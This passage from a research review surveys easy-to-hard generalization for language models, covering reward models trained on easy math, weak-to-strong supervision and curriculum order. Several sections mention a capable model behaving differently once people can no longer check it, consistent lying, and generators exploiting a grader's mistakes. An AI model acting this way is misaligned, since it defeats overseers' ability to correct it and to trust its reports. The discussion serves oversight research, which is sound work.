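According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, an earlier study by Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) also found that fine-tuning worked best when training and test questions were similarly hard. That study, *Easy2Hard-Bench*, gave numerical difficulty scores to the questions in six datasets. For GSM8k, ARC and a commonsense test, it used models' answers from a leaderboard. For the other three, it used the share of contestants who solved each competition problem, and the results of programmers on Codeforces and chess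 players on the site Lichess. The programming and chess scores came from a chess-style rating system that treats each attempt as a match between a person and a problem. The model-based scores also depended on human opinion, because the researchers chose a subset of leaderboard models whose ranking best matched that of human annotators.

### Hard for people and hard for models

Without such a selection, the two kinds of difficulty are only weakly related. Kordi and her colleagues calculated rank correlations between their difficulty scores and human measures such as school grade, expert rating and answer length, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, followed by 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. Most were weaker than 0.3 in either direction. A measure that tracked difficulty on one dataset did not necessarily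 do so on another. Longer answers went with harder questions in MATH but with easier ones in MMLU-Pro (−0.28), and the number of steps had no real relation to difficulty in MATH (−0.08). That last correlation might be higher if the data included MATH problems below level 5, because correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range.

Some questions' difficulty rankings disagree sharply with their grade levels. A 3rd-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving landed in the hardest tenth of ARC, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An 8th-grade question about a drawback of building dams landed in the easiest tenth. In MMLU-Pro, a high-school question in the hardest tenth asks how many people a pollster must survey for a margin of error of at most 2.5%. The usual formula gives 1,536.6, which must be rounded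 up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. A model can use the right formula and still choose the wrong answer, so the ranking partly measures how many traps a question contains.

A question with a wrong answer key would also look hard, because a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong. The researchers checked samples from the hardest levels and found no systematic problem. In the hardest level of GSM8k, they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of that level.

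The weak correlations suggest that curriculum designers can't rely on easily obtained difficulty measures, such as school grade, to predict what models will get wrong. ARC questions from each grade were spread roughly evenly over the ten levels. A curriculum that moved from 3rd-grade to 8th-grade science would therefore be close to random order in difficulty for models. If it did no better than random order, we would learn little about whether models benefit from starting with questions that are easy for them.

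A fixed ranking from thousands of models describes what is hard for a typical leaderboard model, which may differ from what is hard for the model being trained. It also requires a large archive of answers, which exists for public benchmarks but not for a company's private training data.

### Training on hard questions and testing on easy ones

The results on BBH suggest that models that can answer hard questions can't necessarily answer easier ones, even though people tend to assume that anyone who knows calculus can do arithmetic. The researchers warn that a high score on a very difficult benchmark doesn't guarantee competence on easier questions. A developer with plenty of hard data may therefore still need the easy stage.

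In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same assumption with pairs of questions. They took easy problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following, had GPT-4 write harder versions, and had people select and correct them. Each easy question had to require only part of what the hard one required. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

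Their consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly. If P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the model's chances on the easy and hard question of pair i, the score is

Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ).

A perfectly consistent solver would score 100%. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models tested, averaged 92.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 65.5%. These models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Yang and colleagues also found that hard examples raised consistency more than easy ones, both in fine-tuning and in the prompt.

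This result seems to contradict the BBH result, perhaps because the two studies trained on different kinds of hard question. Counting the windows involves counting the bedrooms, so training on the hard question in each pair also gives practice on the easy one. A hard BBH question needn't contain an easy one. The consistency score is also based mainly on easy questions whose harder version the model can solve, whereas the BBH result is accuracy on all the easy questions. When Hase and colleagues tested on easy questions, training on hard examples worked better for some datasets and training on easy examples worked better for others.

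### Possible reasons for the conflict

Kordi and her colleagues say their results directly challenge the claim that easy data can replace hard data. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated generalization because they used human measures of difficulty, only two or three levels, and fewer kinds of task. But Kordi and her colleagues also changed the models, the training and the comparison, and some of these changes may explain more of the difference in results.

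The difficulty measure probably explains part of the conflict. If human and model difficulty barely correlate, many college questions will be easy for models, and good results on them needn't mean that a model can handle questions that are hard for models. The top level of the leaderboard ranking contains the questions that most models fail. Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning have mostly not been enough for these questions, so there is less existing ability to elicit.

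However, Hase and colleagues also tested one model-based measure, and easy data still recovered most of the gap. They called the bottom 30% of questions on this measure easy and the top 30% hard, which is roughly a comparison of the lowest three levels with the highest three. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on the easiest level already did badly from the sixth level up, so three wide groups should have revealed a decline that large. Neither the source of the difficulty scores nor the finer scale can fully explain the disagreement.

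The two studies also measure the benefit of easy data differently. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data, while the newer study reports only the gain over the untrained model. Suppose a model gets 30% of the hardest questions right before training, 31% after training on easy questions and 31% after training on hard ones. By the first method, easy training recovers 100% of the gain from hard training, but by the second it gains only one point and looks like a failure. This may well explain the ARC results, since nothing in the newer study improved them by much. It is a less likely explanation for MMLU-Pro, where training helped at nearby difficulty levels and did worse at distant ones.

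The choice of models could greatly affect the results. The main results from 2024 are for a base model, while instruction tuning has probably already done much of the elicitation in the newer models. In a hypothetical case, any set of exam questions raises a base model's score on hard questions by 20 points, and hard examples add another 2. Easy data recovers 20/22 of the gap, or 91%. An instruction-tuned version of the same model already has the 20 points, so easy data adds nothing, hard data adds 2, and the recovery is zero. Hard examples add two points more than easy ones in both cases, so both studies could be right. However, Hase and colleagues included the chat version of Llama 2 and still describe their findings as robust across models, which weakens this argument. But a chat model from 2023 had probably received much less training on exam-style problems than Qwen2.5.

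This explains a missing gain more easily than a loss. When the fine-tuned model scores below the original, the training must have damaged something, and five epochs of updates to every weight can do more damage than the much lighter methods of the 2024 study. The failed first attempt at MATH shows that the style of the training text can cause such damage. Choosing the wrong level didn't cause it there, because the damage affected all the models whenever they trained on the benchmark's own answers or solutions.

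Differences in subject might explain why the losses grow with distance from the training level, which general damage wouldn't. The researchers sorted each dataset by difficulty without balancing the levels by topic. BBH is a collection of separate tasks, and its easiest level includes evaluating "( not True ) and True and False". If such logic puzzles fill the easiest level and other tasks fill the hardest, a model trained on one level and tested on the other has to generalize to a new task as well as a new difficulty. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and could have the same problem. The decline with distance would then be real, but a developer could avoid it by training on every task, even with only easy examples of each.

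Small samples are the least convincing explanation for the main result. They matter for MuSR, where a score near 50% on 76 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so single cells of its grid mean little. The researchers also left two other datasets out of their main results because training on levels of fewer than 55 questions had produced no measurable learning. But the clearest failures were on MMLU-Pro and BBH, which have the largest levels. On 1,203 questions, the margin is only about 3 points. The 2024 study also trained on fewer examples than either of these datasets has per level.

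Answer length may have distorted the scores too. The tests cut off every written answer after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A chat model that writes long explanations could be cut off before giving its result, and fine-tuning on short solutions would then raise its score without making it better at solving the problems. This could affect GSM8k and especially MATH, but not a test that only compares the probabilities of the answer options.

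### The comparison that would settle it

The most useful missing number is on the empty diagonal. A researcher could get it by splitting each level in half, training on one half and testing on the other. MMLU-Pro is large enough for this. One copy of a model could be fine-tuned on 600 questions from the easiest level and another on 600 from the hardest. Both copies, and the original model without fine-tuning, would then be tested on the remaining 600 or so questions from the hardest level. This would provide all three terms needed to calculate the supervision gap recovered. Both training sets should have the same mix of subjects, as far as the data allows.

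She would then repeat the experiment with the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, and with levels based on school grade instead of model failures. If easy data recovered most of the gap for the base model but little for the instruction-tuned one, the models' starting points would explain the conflict. If easy data recovered much of the gap in both versions with levels based on grade, but little with levels based on failures, the difficulty measure would explain it. Comparing five epochs of fine-tuning with ten prompt examples for each version would show how much of the loss comes from heavy training. If balancing the subjects removed the decline, difficulty would have had little to do with the decline.

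Kordi and her colleagues advise including a range of difficulties in the training data. They infer this from the failures of single levels, and never trained on a mixture. Training on 600 questions drawn evenly from all ten levels would test the advice directly. If the mixture matched the hard set on the hardest questions and beat it on the rest, developers would have good reason to keep every level in the data. The researchers also leave open whether a curriculum ordered by their difficulty scores would help, and this test would not settle that.

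## Grading hard problems with a reward model trained on easy ones

The experiments so far used easy data to train models that answer questions. Easy data can also train a model that grades answers, and grading may carry over to hard problems better than answering does. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easy math problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. If this works, a developer needs hard problems but not their answers. Which levels of difficulty the training problems must cover is then a separate question from which levels the labels must cover.

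### Writing solutions

Sun and colleagues used MATH, whose 12,500 competition problems come in five levels. They counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and tested on MATH500, a standard 500-problem subset. Their models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model built on Meta's Code Llama. Llemma dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards. The 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 scored 71.6% on MATH500 in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), about twice Llemma's best score with a single attempt per problem.

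The solutions that come with MATH skip many steps, so the researchers trained on solutions written by other models. These included PRM800K, written by a base version of GPT-4, and MetaMath, written by ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned Llemma on either all five difficulty levels or only the easy ones. The gap in accuracy was largest for the 34-billion-parameter model trained on MetaMath, which scored 35.4% on the whole test after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on the easy ones. The gap was 1.4 points for the smaller model trained on MetaMath, and 0.8 points for both sizes trained on PRM800K.

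For the smaller model, Sun and colleagues also report scores on the hard problems separately and add a model trained only on hard ones. With MetaMath, training on easy levels gave 14.9% on the hard problems, training on hard levels gave 15.3%, and training on all levels gave 13.7%. The percentages imply that the test has 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so these scores are 39, 40 and 36 correct answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty generalizing both from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy ones, but a difference of one correct answer is no evidence of difficulty from easy to hard. This looks more like the result of Hase and colleagues, who found that training on easy data works about as well as training on hard data, except that here both do badly.

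### Marking the answer or marking the steps

An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer is correct. Sun and colleagues produced these labels automatically by sampling 32 solutions to each easy problem and comparing their final answers with the known one. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. For PRM800K, people judged every step. For MetaMath, the researchers used the Math-Shepherd dataset, whose labels estimate the quality of a step from how often a model reaches the right answer in several attempts to continue from it.

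They also trained a reward model on both process and outcome labels. On balanced samples, where guessing would score 50%, the outcome model classified 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of final results correctly. The process model was better on steps (80.4%) but worse on results (63.5%). The combined model nearly matched the process model on steps (79.8%) and was better than both on results (74.4%).

Grading may carry over to harder problems because process models score individual steps. A level 5 problem can take many more steps than a level 2 problem, but many of the steps are of the same kind, such as expanding a bracket or converting hours to seconds. Outcome models may benefit from this too. Their scores agreed more closely with the process models' scores than with the correctness of the final answers, so they had apparently learned something about bad steps from labels that covered only the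 results.

Theory also gives a reason to expect grading to be easier than solving. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one can take extremely long. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a verifier as a reward model that scores every correct response higher than every incorrect one by at least some fixed margin, and argues that a model can learn to do this without learning to produce correct responses. The argument shows that such graders are possible, but not that training on easy problems will produce one that works on hard problems.

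### Votes weighted by reward

A developer can use a reward model without any further training of the model that writes the solutions. In majority voting, that model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer wins. In weighted voting, each solution counts in proportion to its reward. If solution i ends in answer aᵢ and has reward rᵢ, the winner is the answer a with the largest total

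Σ rᵢ, summed over all i with aᵢ = a.

For a process reward model, Sun and colleagues set rᵢ to the product of all the step scores, so one very low score nearly cancels that solution's vote.

In one example, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the question is how many metres long the hallway is. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units. The correct answer, 10, got 99 votes. The reward model gave low scores to the steps that mixed up the units, and the total score was 11.3 for the answer 36 and 23.7 for the answer 10. Weighted voting therefore chose the right answer to a level 5 problem, although the reward model had trained only on levels 1 to 3.

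With 1,024 solutions per problem from the 34-billion-parameter model, majority voting solved 46.5% of the whole test and weighted voting solved 52.5%. On easy problems, the score rose from about 68.5% to 74.4%. On hard problems, it rose from 26.4% to roughly 32.5%, a figure derived from the overall and easy scores. Sun and colleagues describe the advantage as more pronounced on harder tasks, which is true in relative terms, but it is about the same in percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter reward model also raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score on hard problems, from 26.4% to 30.7%.

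Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. But every reward model in their voting experiments trained only on easy data. A reward model trained on all five levels might have added six points on the hard problems or fifteen, so we can't tell how much of the possible benefit the easy labels provided. The reward models worked best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability, where a plausible step can easily hide a wrong assumption.

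### Training on the reward model's scores

Voting over 1,024 solutions is expensive, so Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train the 7-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning. On easy problems, the generator earned reward for a correct final answer and, in some runs, for good steps as well. On hard problems, the only reward came from the reward model, because the training did not use their answers. They mainly used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and an iterated version of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions. These are the results with MetaMath, in percent of problems solved at the first attempt:

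| Training after fine-tuning on easy levels | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO, easy problems, known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO, all problems, known answers at every level | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| PPO, all problems, known answers for easy ones only, plus reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO, easy problems, known answers plus reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
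| DPO, all problems, known answers for easy ones only, plus reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the 34.0% because the previous best result of this kind, from a model trained on all levels, was 33.0%, or five fewer correct answers out of 500. Matching a fully supervised model without hard labels is still an achievement, but nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. Reinforcement learning added 23 correct answers on the 238 easy problems and three on the 262 hard ones. With PRM800K, the starting point was lower and the best run improved more, rising from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard problems (seven more correct answers) and from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy ones.

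Voting helped much more on hard problems than reinforcement learning did, possibly because a correct solution only had to appear among the 1,024 often enough for the reward model to select it, whereas the generator had a single attempt in the reinforcement learning test.

The hard problems themselves contributed very little. In the PPO runs, adding them along with the reward model raised the hard score from 15.3% to 16.0%, a gain of two problems, and either change could be responsible. In the DPO runs, the hard score was 34.0% without training on any hard problems and fell to 10.7% when they were added. This drop is hard to interpret. According to the description of the method, two solutions formed a training pair only if their scores differed by more than 1. Scores on a problem with no known answer lie between 0 and 1, so such a problem should never have produced a pair.

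Known answers to the hard problems didn't help either. PPO with answers at every level did worse on hard problems than PPO with easy problems alone. With PRM800K, training only on hard problems with known answers lowered the score on hard problems from 12.2% to 9.2%. Llemma probably solved too few of them to learn from its successes, a difficulty that also arises with stronger models. A developer with a model this weak would sensibly have trained it on easy problems only. The study didn't compare different orders of problems, so it doesn't show whether moving gradually to harder ones would have worked better.

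### Programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the voting part of the study with APPS, a collection of programming problems in three grades: introductory, interview and competition. They fine-tuned Code Llama and trained an outcome reward model, both on introductory problems, then used the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs. Unlike voting, this method, called best-of-n, doesn't require several programs to agree on an answer. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

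| 34-billion-parameter Code Llama | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on all grades, one program | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| trained on introductory, one program | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| trained on introductory, best of 16 by reward model | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 13.0% |

Grading solved 14 more of the 300 interview problems, a substantial gain. On competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three out of 100, which is too few to conclude anything. A perfect grader would have found a working program for 18.3% of the interview problems and 8% of the competition ones, so the reward model missed many correct programs. The comparison with a single program also favors the method somewhat, because sampling and grading 16 programs takes far more computation.

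### Supervising only what people can judge

Sun and colleagues see these experiments as a small-scale model of scalable oversight. People can reliably judge solutions to easy tasks. A reward model learns from these judgments and then grades solutions to tasks too hard for people to judge. Developers can use those grades to train a stronger generator or to pick among its solutions. Nobody needs the answer to a hard task in this process. The researchers mention the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, as an example of a task with plenty of questions but no solutions.

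The argument depends most on its second step. Hase and colleagues made a simpler version of the argument, that easy examples elicit an ability to answer that the model already has. With a reward model, the generator may produce solutions that it would rarely have chosen on its own, and the grader only has to recognise them. The voting results support this for problems a little harder than the training set, but they do not test a much larger gap, such as the one between school mathematics and an open research problem. The findings of Kordi and her colleagues on answering questions give some reason to expect worse results as the gap grows.

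### Unreliable labels instead of easy ones

Instead of restricting itself to easy tasks, a developer could ask people to label the hard ones and accept that many labels will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case with a small model in the role of the fallible human. The small model labels the data, a larger model trains on those labels, and the researchers check whether the larger one ends up better than its teacher. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, has the same form as the supervision gap recovered:

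(Student − Teacher) / (Ceiling − Teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. In this and later work, students often outperformed their teachers, presumably because they already had the relevant ability and didn't copy every mistake their teachers made.

A model trained on correct labels for easy tasks may generalize wrongly to hard ones, which it has never seen. A model trained on faulty labels for hard tasks may learn the faults, especially if they follow a pattern. If doctors consistently overrate a certain treatment, the error will be as easy for the model to predict as the truth. In practice a developer would face both problems, because human labels become gradually less reliable as tasks become harder.

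In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike proposed using such generalization together with methods that extend what people can judge. He was then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In one example, people judge answers with the help of an AI assistant, and the developer trains the strongest available model on these judgments as the reward model. In another, two models debate a question, people judge some of the debates, and a reward model trained on their judgments grades new debates. A developer could also break a hard task into pieces small enough to judge and use the reward model only for those pieces. This last proposal is closest to the process reward models of Sun and colleagues.

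Leike would rely on generalization alone only for tasks that people can't judge even with help, such as those where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it. He calls training on tasks that nobody can check a "leap of faith" and says he is not a fan of it. He worries that a very capable model could detect when people can no longer check its work and behave differently from then on. He therefore also suggests using the generalizing reward model only to test, not train, a model that people have supervised in some other way.

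### Tasks without known answers

As in the study by Hase and colleagues, every hard problem in these experiments had a known answer. Sun and colleagues withheld these answers from training, which is arguably the best way to imitate unsolved problems. However, they picked the best checkpoint of each reinforcement learning run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems still helped to select the models. The effect was probably small, but someone working on unsolved problems couldn't use such answers to choose a checkpoint.

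The gap is wider for tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on different sets of 5,000 prompts. In one run, an automatic check rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. In another, a reward model trained on human preferences scored responses to open-ended chat prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another model judges open-ended responses, Qwen3's win rate was 4.3% before this training, 29.9% after training on mathematics and 61.2% after training on chat. Training on checkable problems therefore improved open-ended responses, but less than half as much as training on chat did.

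Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete. The chat-trained model scored 79.2% on MATH500 and the mathematics-trained one 79.8%, even though the chat-trained model had never received a reward for a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model may itself have learned something about correctness. The reward model seemed less useful on some of the harder benchmarks, though. Training on mathematics problems with the reward model instead of the automatic check raised the MATH500 score by 7.2 points rather than 8.2. The gain was 4.8 points rather than 6.6 on AIME, and 0.1 rather than 2.6 on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

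Yin and colleagues used an existing reward model that had already learned from human preferences, so their study doesn't show how a reward model would perform if trained only on labels from easy tasks. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained weak-to-strong reward models on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others of the same type, for instance training on one set of harmlessness judgments and testing on another. A Qwen3 student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on but by only 0.52 on another. A second method recovered 1,537.5% of the performance gap on its own dataset, probably because the gap was tiny, and had slightly negative transfer to another dataset.

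Le and colleagues got better results by penalising the student for moving too far from its pretrained internal representations. This version was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. The result fits the idea that the pretrained model already had much of the useful judgment, and that fine-tuning can destroy it. Even so, one of these students did 2.61 points worse than its much smaller teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. If a reward model transfers poorly between two sets of opinions about helpfulness, developers should be cautious about using one trained on school mathematics to grade scientific judgment.

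Some fields may also offer very little to generalize from. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) estimated how much of people's shared preferences written criteria and automatic checks can each capture in 28 tasks. The two shares were correlated (0.63). Code, mathematics and law had the most room for automatic checks. For peer review of scientific papers, neither checks nor written criteria captured what a trained model could learn from the preferences themselves. Peer review is also the kind of task where scalable oversight would be most useful.

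### Approval and truth

A reward model may learn to predict what its graders would approve of instead of what is correct. On easy tasks the two coincide, because competent graders approve correct answers and reject wrong ones. Training on easy tasks therefore doesn't determine which of the two the model will predict on harder tasks, where graders make mistakes. People labelled the solution steps in PRM800K, so a reward model that predicted their labels perfectly would also mark as correct any error they regularly miss.

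The same ambiguity affects the generator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes honesty, which means reporting one's own best guess, from truthfulness, which requires the report to be true, so an agent with mistaken beliefs can be honest and still say something false. On easy questions, a well-informed model gets the same reward whether it reports its best guess or predicts what the grader will approve, so success on them doesn't guarantee honesty on harder ones. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate.

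They also tested how methods that use easy data or no labels behave when a question has no correct answer. They mixed solutions to school math problems with political value judgments, which a good method should score near the middle. All the methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the math. A reward model with this overconfidence would give strong rewards on questions where it has no basis for them. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped in some of their tests, but not reliably.

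There is little direct evidence on whether honesty carries over from checkable tasks, but skill clearly doesn't guarantee it. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, found that the share of assessments tagged for overclaiming ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same overall score, but their rates were 32.6% and 9.7%. *K-Bench* can't trace this difference to any particular training choice, but it does suggest that developers can improve honesty separately from skill, because much of the relevant behaviour, such as whether the agent checked its sources, is easy to measure automatically.

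To address the approval problem, Leike proposes checking a model's claims against each other in as many ways as possible. The model's answer to a large task should match its answers to the parts, and should stay the same when someone rephrases the question. A model that passes every check is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each additional check makes lying consistently harder. These checks are better at catching a model that makes up answers as it goes than at catching mistakes the graders share, because a model can consistently repeat a false belief held by everyone who labelled the easy data.

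### Exploiting the grader

Even a fairly accurate reward model gives high scores to some wrong solutions, and a generator trained on those scores may learn to produce more such solutions. A mild version of this problem appears in the voting experiments. When Sun and colleagues took only the highest-scoring of 1,024 solutions from the 34-billion-parameter model, they got 46.3%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote and about six points worse than weighted voting. Weighted voting is less sensitive to one overrated solution because it sums scores over hundreds of solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect that their reward models were too weak for selecting a single solution from so many on difficult problems.

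Reinforcement learning applies this pressure repeatedly, because each round shifts the generator toward whatever scored well in the last. Leike noted that his team had not yet studied how well reward models trained by weak-to-strong generalization hold up under optimization. As defences, Sun and colleagues penalised the generator for drifting far from its starting point and used the validation problems to decide when to stop. The second defence requires known answers. Without them, a developer would see the reward rise whether the solutions were improving or the generator was finding more of the grader's mistakes. She could include hard problems with known answers in the training run as a warning signal, but a generator can start exploiting the grader on essays while still solving mathematics problems correctly.

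## Easy-to-hard order against random order at equal training budget

A developer who keeps every difficulty level in the training data still has to choose an order. If she adds an easy stage of 1,000 updates before her usual 5,000 and the model improves, the extra updates could explain the improvement just as well as the order could. For a fair comparison, the sorted and shuffled runs need the same training budget.

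An equal training budget can mean different things. Hard problems are longer, so equal numbers of updates don't use equal amounts of computation. Two runs can also make equally many updates on different mixtures of problems, and then the comparison partly reflects content rather than order. The result may also hold only for the chosen budget. Wu and colleagues found that, with correct labels, easy-first order helped their image classifiers only when training was very short. A test with only one large budget would miss a curriculum that reaches the same performance sooner.

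### Litres of milk, knights and knaves

Mordig and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the order of training examples matters for pretrained language models. They chose problems where a curriculum should help, because every hard problem contains easier ones of the same type.

The first type of problem is a chain of comparisons and transfers, and its difficulty is the number of steps in the solution. At difficulty 2, Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more from Chris, and then has 5 more than Alex, so Alex has 29 − 5 = 24. At difficulty 5, Alexander has 20 litres of milk, which is 16 more than Matthew. Olivia has 19 more than Matthew. Ava has 12 fewer than Olivia, then gets 10 from Abigail. Emma has 4 more than Ava. Finding Emma's amount takes five steps, which give 4, 23, 11, 21 and finally 25. Without Emma, this is a problem of difficulty 4, so a model that can already solve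 that problem only has to learn one more step.

The second type asks for the total of several people's possessions, and its difficulty is the number of amounts to add. The third is a logic puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the inhabitants' claims, and difficulty is the number of inhabitants. A program generated all the problems, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers in pretraining.

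The six models came from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families and had 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. Mordig and colleagues trained them on the lower difficulty levels and tested them on those levels and on higher ones. For the chain problems, they trained on levels 1 to 5 and tested on levels up to 18. They used both supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning, mainly GRPO.

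They compared five schedules. For the chain problems, each consisted of 12 passes of 4,096 problems:

- Random order draws from all five levels in every pass.
- One easy-to-hard schedule spends two passes on each level and then drops it for the next.
- The other easy-to-hard schedule also moves up every two passes, but keeps the earlier levels in the mix.
- Two hard-to-easy schedules do the same from the top down.

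The four sorted schedules end with two extra passes of their last phase. This makes the training budgets equal, but the schedules still differ in how much they train on each level. The first easy-to-hard schedule spends a third of its training on level 5, whereas random order spends a fifth. The second easy-to-hard schedule spends about 7% on level 5 and 41% on level 1. These differences complicate the comparison, although they would matter more if the schedules had produced different results.

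### The same accuracy in either order

They didn't. On the hardest chain problems, with 11 to 18 steps, random order and the first easy-to-hard schedule were never more than two percentage points apart after GRPO:

| Model | Untrained | Random order | Easy-to-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20% | 28% | 30% |
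| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Each percentage is based on 1,024 test problems, so a score near 27% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Easy-to-hard order scored slightly higher for three of the models, but on sums of 16 or more amounts, random order scored one or two points higher for both Llama models and the smaller Qwen3. Training itself had a far larger effect than order did. The smallest Llama solved none of these long sums before training and about half of them afterwards, with either order.

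The gaps are larger at single difficulty levels, and they go in both directions. On sums of 12 amounts, the smallest Qwen3 scored 82% after easy-to-hard training and 74% after random order. On sums of 14, the larger Llama scored 89% after easy-to-hard training and 95% after random order. With only 128 test problems per level, gaps of this size are to be expected by chance. The other three schedules did no better, and neither did training with PPO instead of GRPO. Answer lengths were nearly the same for every schedule, so no order taught the models to reason at greater length.

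The choice of training method mattered more than the order. GRPO usually improved accuracy on problems harder than the training set if the model could already solve some problems of that type. Supervised fine-tuning helped less, and on the sums and the logic puzzles it sometimes made models worse at the harder levels than before training. Mordig and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the structures in the worked solutions, while reinforcement learning makes it search for an answer. However, fine-tuning trained only a small set of additional weights and GRPO trained all of them, so the reward may not be the only reason for the difference.

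### What random order also contains

Both copies in this comparison trained on easy problems, so the null result shows only that putting those problems first was no better than mixing them in. It doesn't show that a developer could have left out the easy problems or trained only on them.

Random order may have provided some of the benefit of a curriculum by mixing easy problems with hard ones. Before training, the smallest Llama solved only 4% of sums with ten amounts, the highest level in its training set. Under random order, nearly every batch also contained shorter sums that it could already solve, so it could earn rewards from the first update. After training with either order, it solved 94% of the ten-amount sums. If almost every problem in the data had been too hard for the model, random order would have given it far fewer rewards to learn from. This may be why curricula have done better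 in experiments on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic.

Mordig and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested models of moderate size at one fixed budget, and note that a curriculum might help at larger scale or with other learning rates. They measured accuracy after the last update, not how quickly the models reached it. Their problems lack the ambiguity of ordinary text, and they didn't test schedules that adapt to the model's progress.

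Another limit is that they calculated their error bars by resampling the test results, which shows how much a score depends on the particular test problems but not how much it would change if they trained the model again. They don't report repeated training runs. The agreement between several models and three types of problem partly makes up for this, since a substantial benefit from easy-to-hard order would probably have shown up in most of them, but a benefit of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

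### Forgetting between stages

A second fixed-budget study, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that random order was better than easy-to-hard order. The researchers pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on generated stories in which people acquire objects and pass them on. They then trained it with GRPO on 220,000 tasks, such as working out who has the red ball at the end. A task could be hard because the ball changes hands many times or because the story has many other objects and people.

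All the schedules covered the same range of difficulty with the same number of tasks. One mixed all the tasks together, one went through three stages from easy to hard, and one went through six. Mixing gave the largest gains, followed by three stages and then six. This ranking held for both kinds of difficulty, whether the questions followed events forward or asked for a missing earlier event.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that at every change of stage, the model starts to forget what it learned in the previous stage and uses part of the budget adjusting to the new one. They add that three recent studies reporting gains from curricula did not hold the total budget fixed. Mordig and colleagues' models showed no such forgetting. Their smallest Llama finished the easy-to-hard schedule on five-step problems and still solved 98% of the one-step problems, the same as after random order. This may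 be because solving a five-step problem also practises single steps, and because the model was about ten times as large as Zhu and colleagues' and had seen far more text.

The ranking is based on average gains over the whole range of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues note that easy-to-hard schedules did help in the harder regions, so a developer who needs a model only for the longest stories might prefer an easy-to-hard schedule. The researchers trained each version only once and warn that gaps of a few points are not a reliable basis for ranking. They didn't repeat the comparison with larger models.

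### Ten ways to sort 20,000 problems

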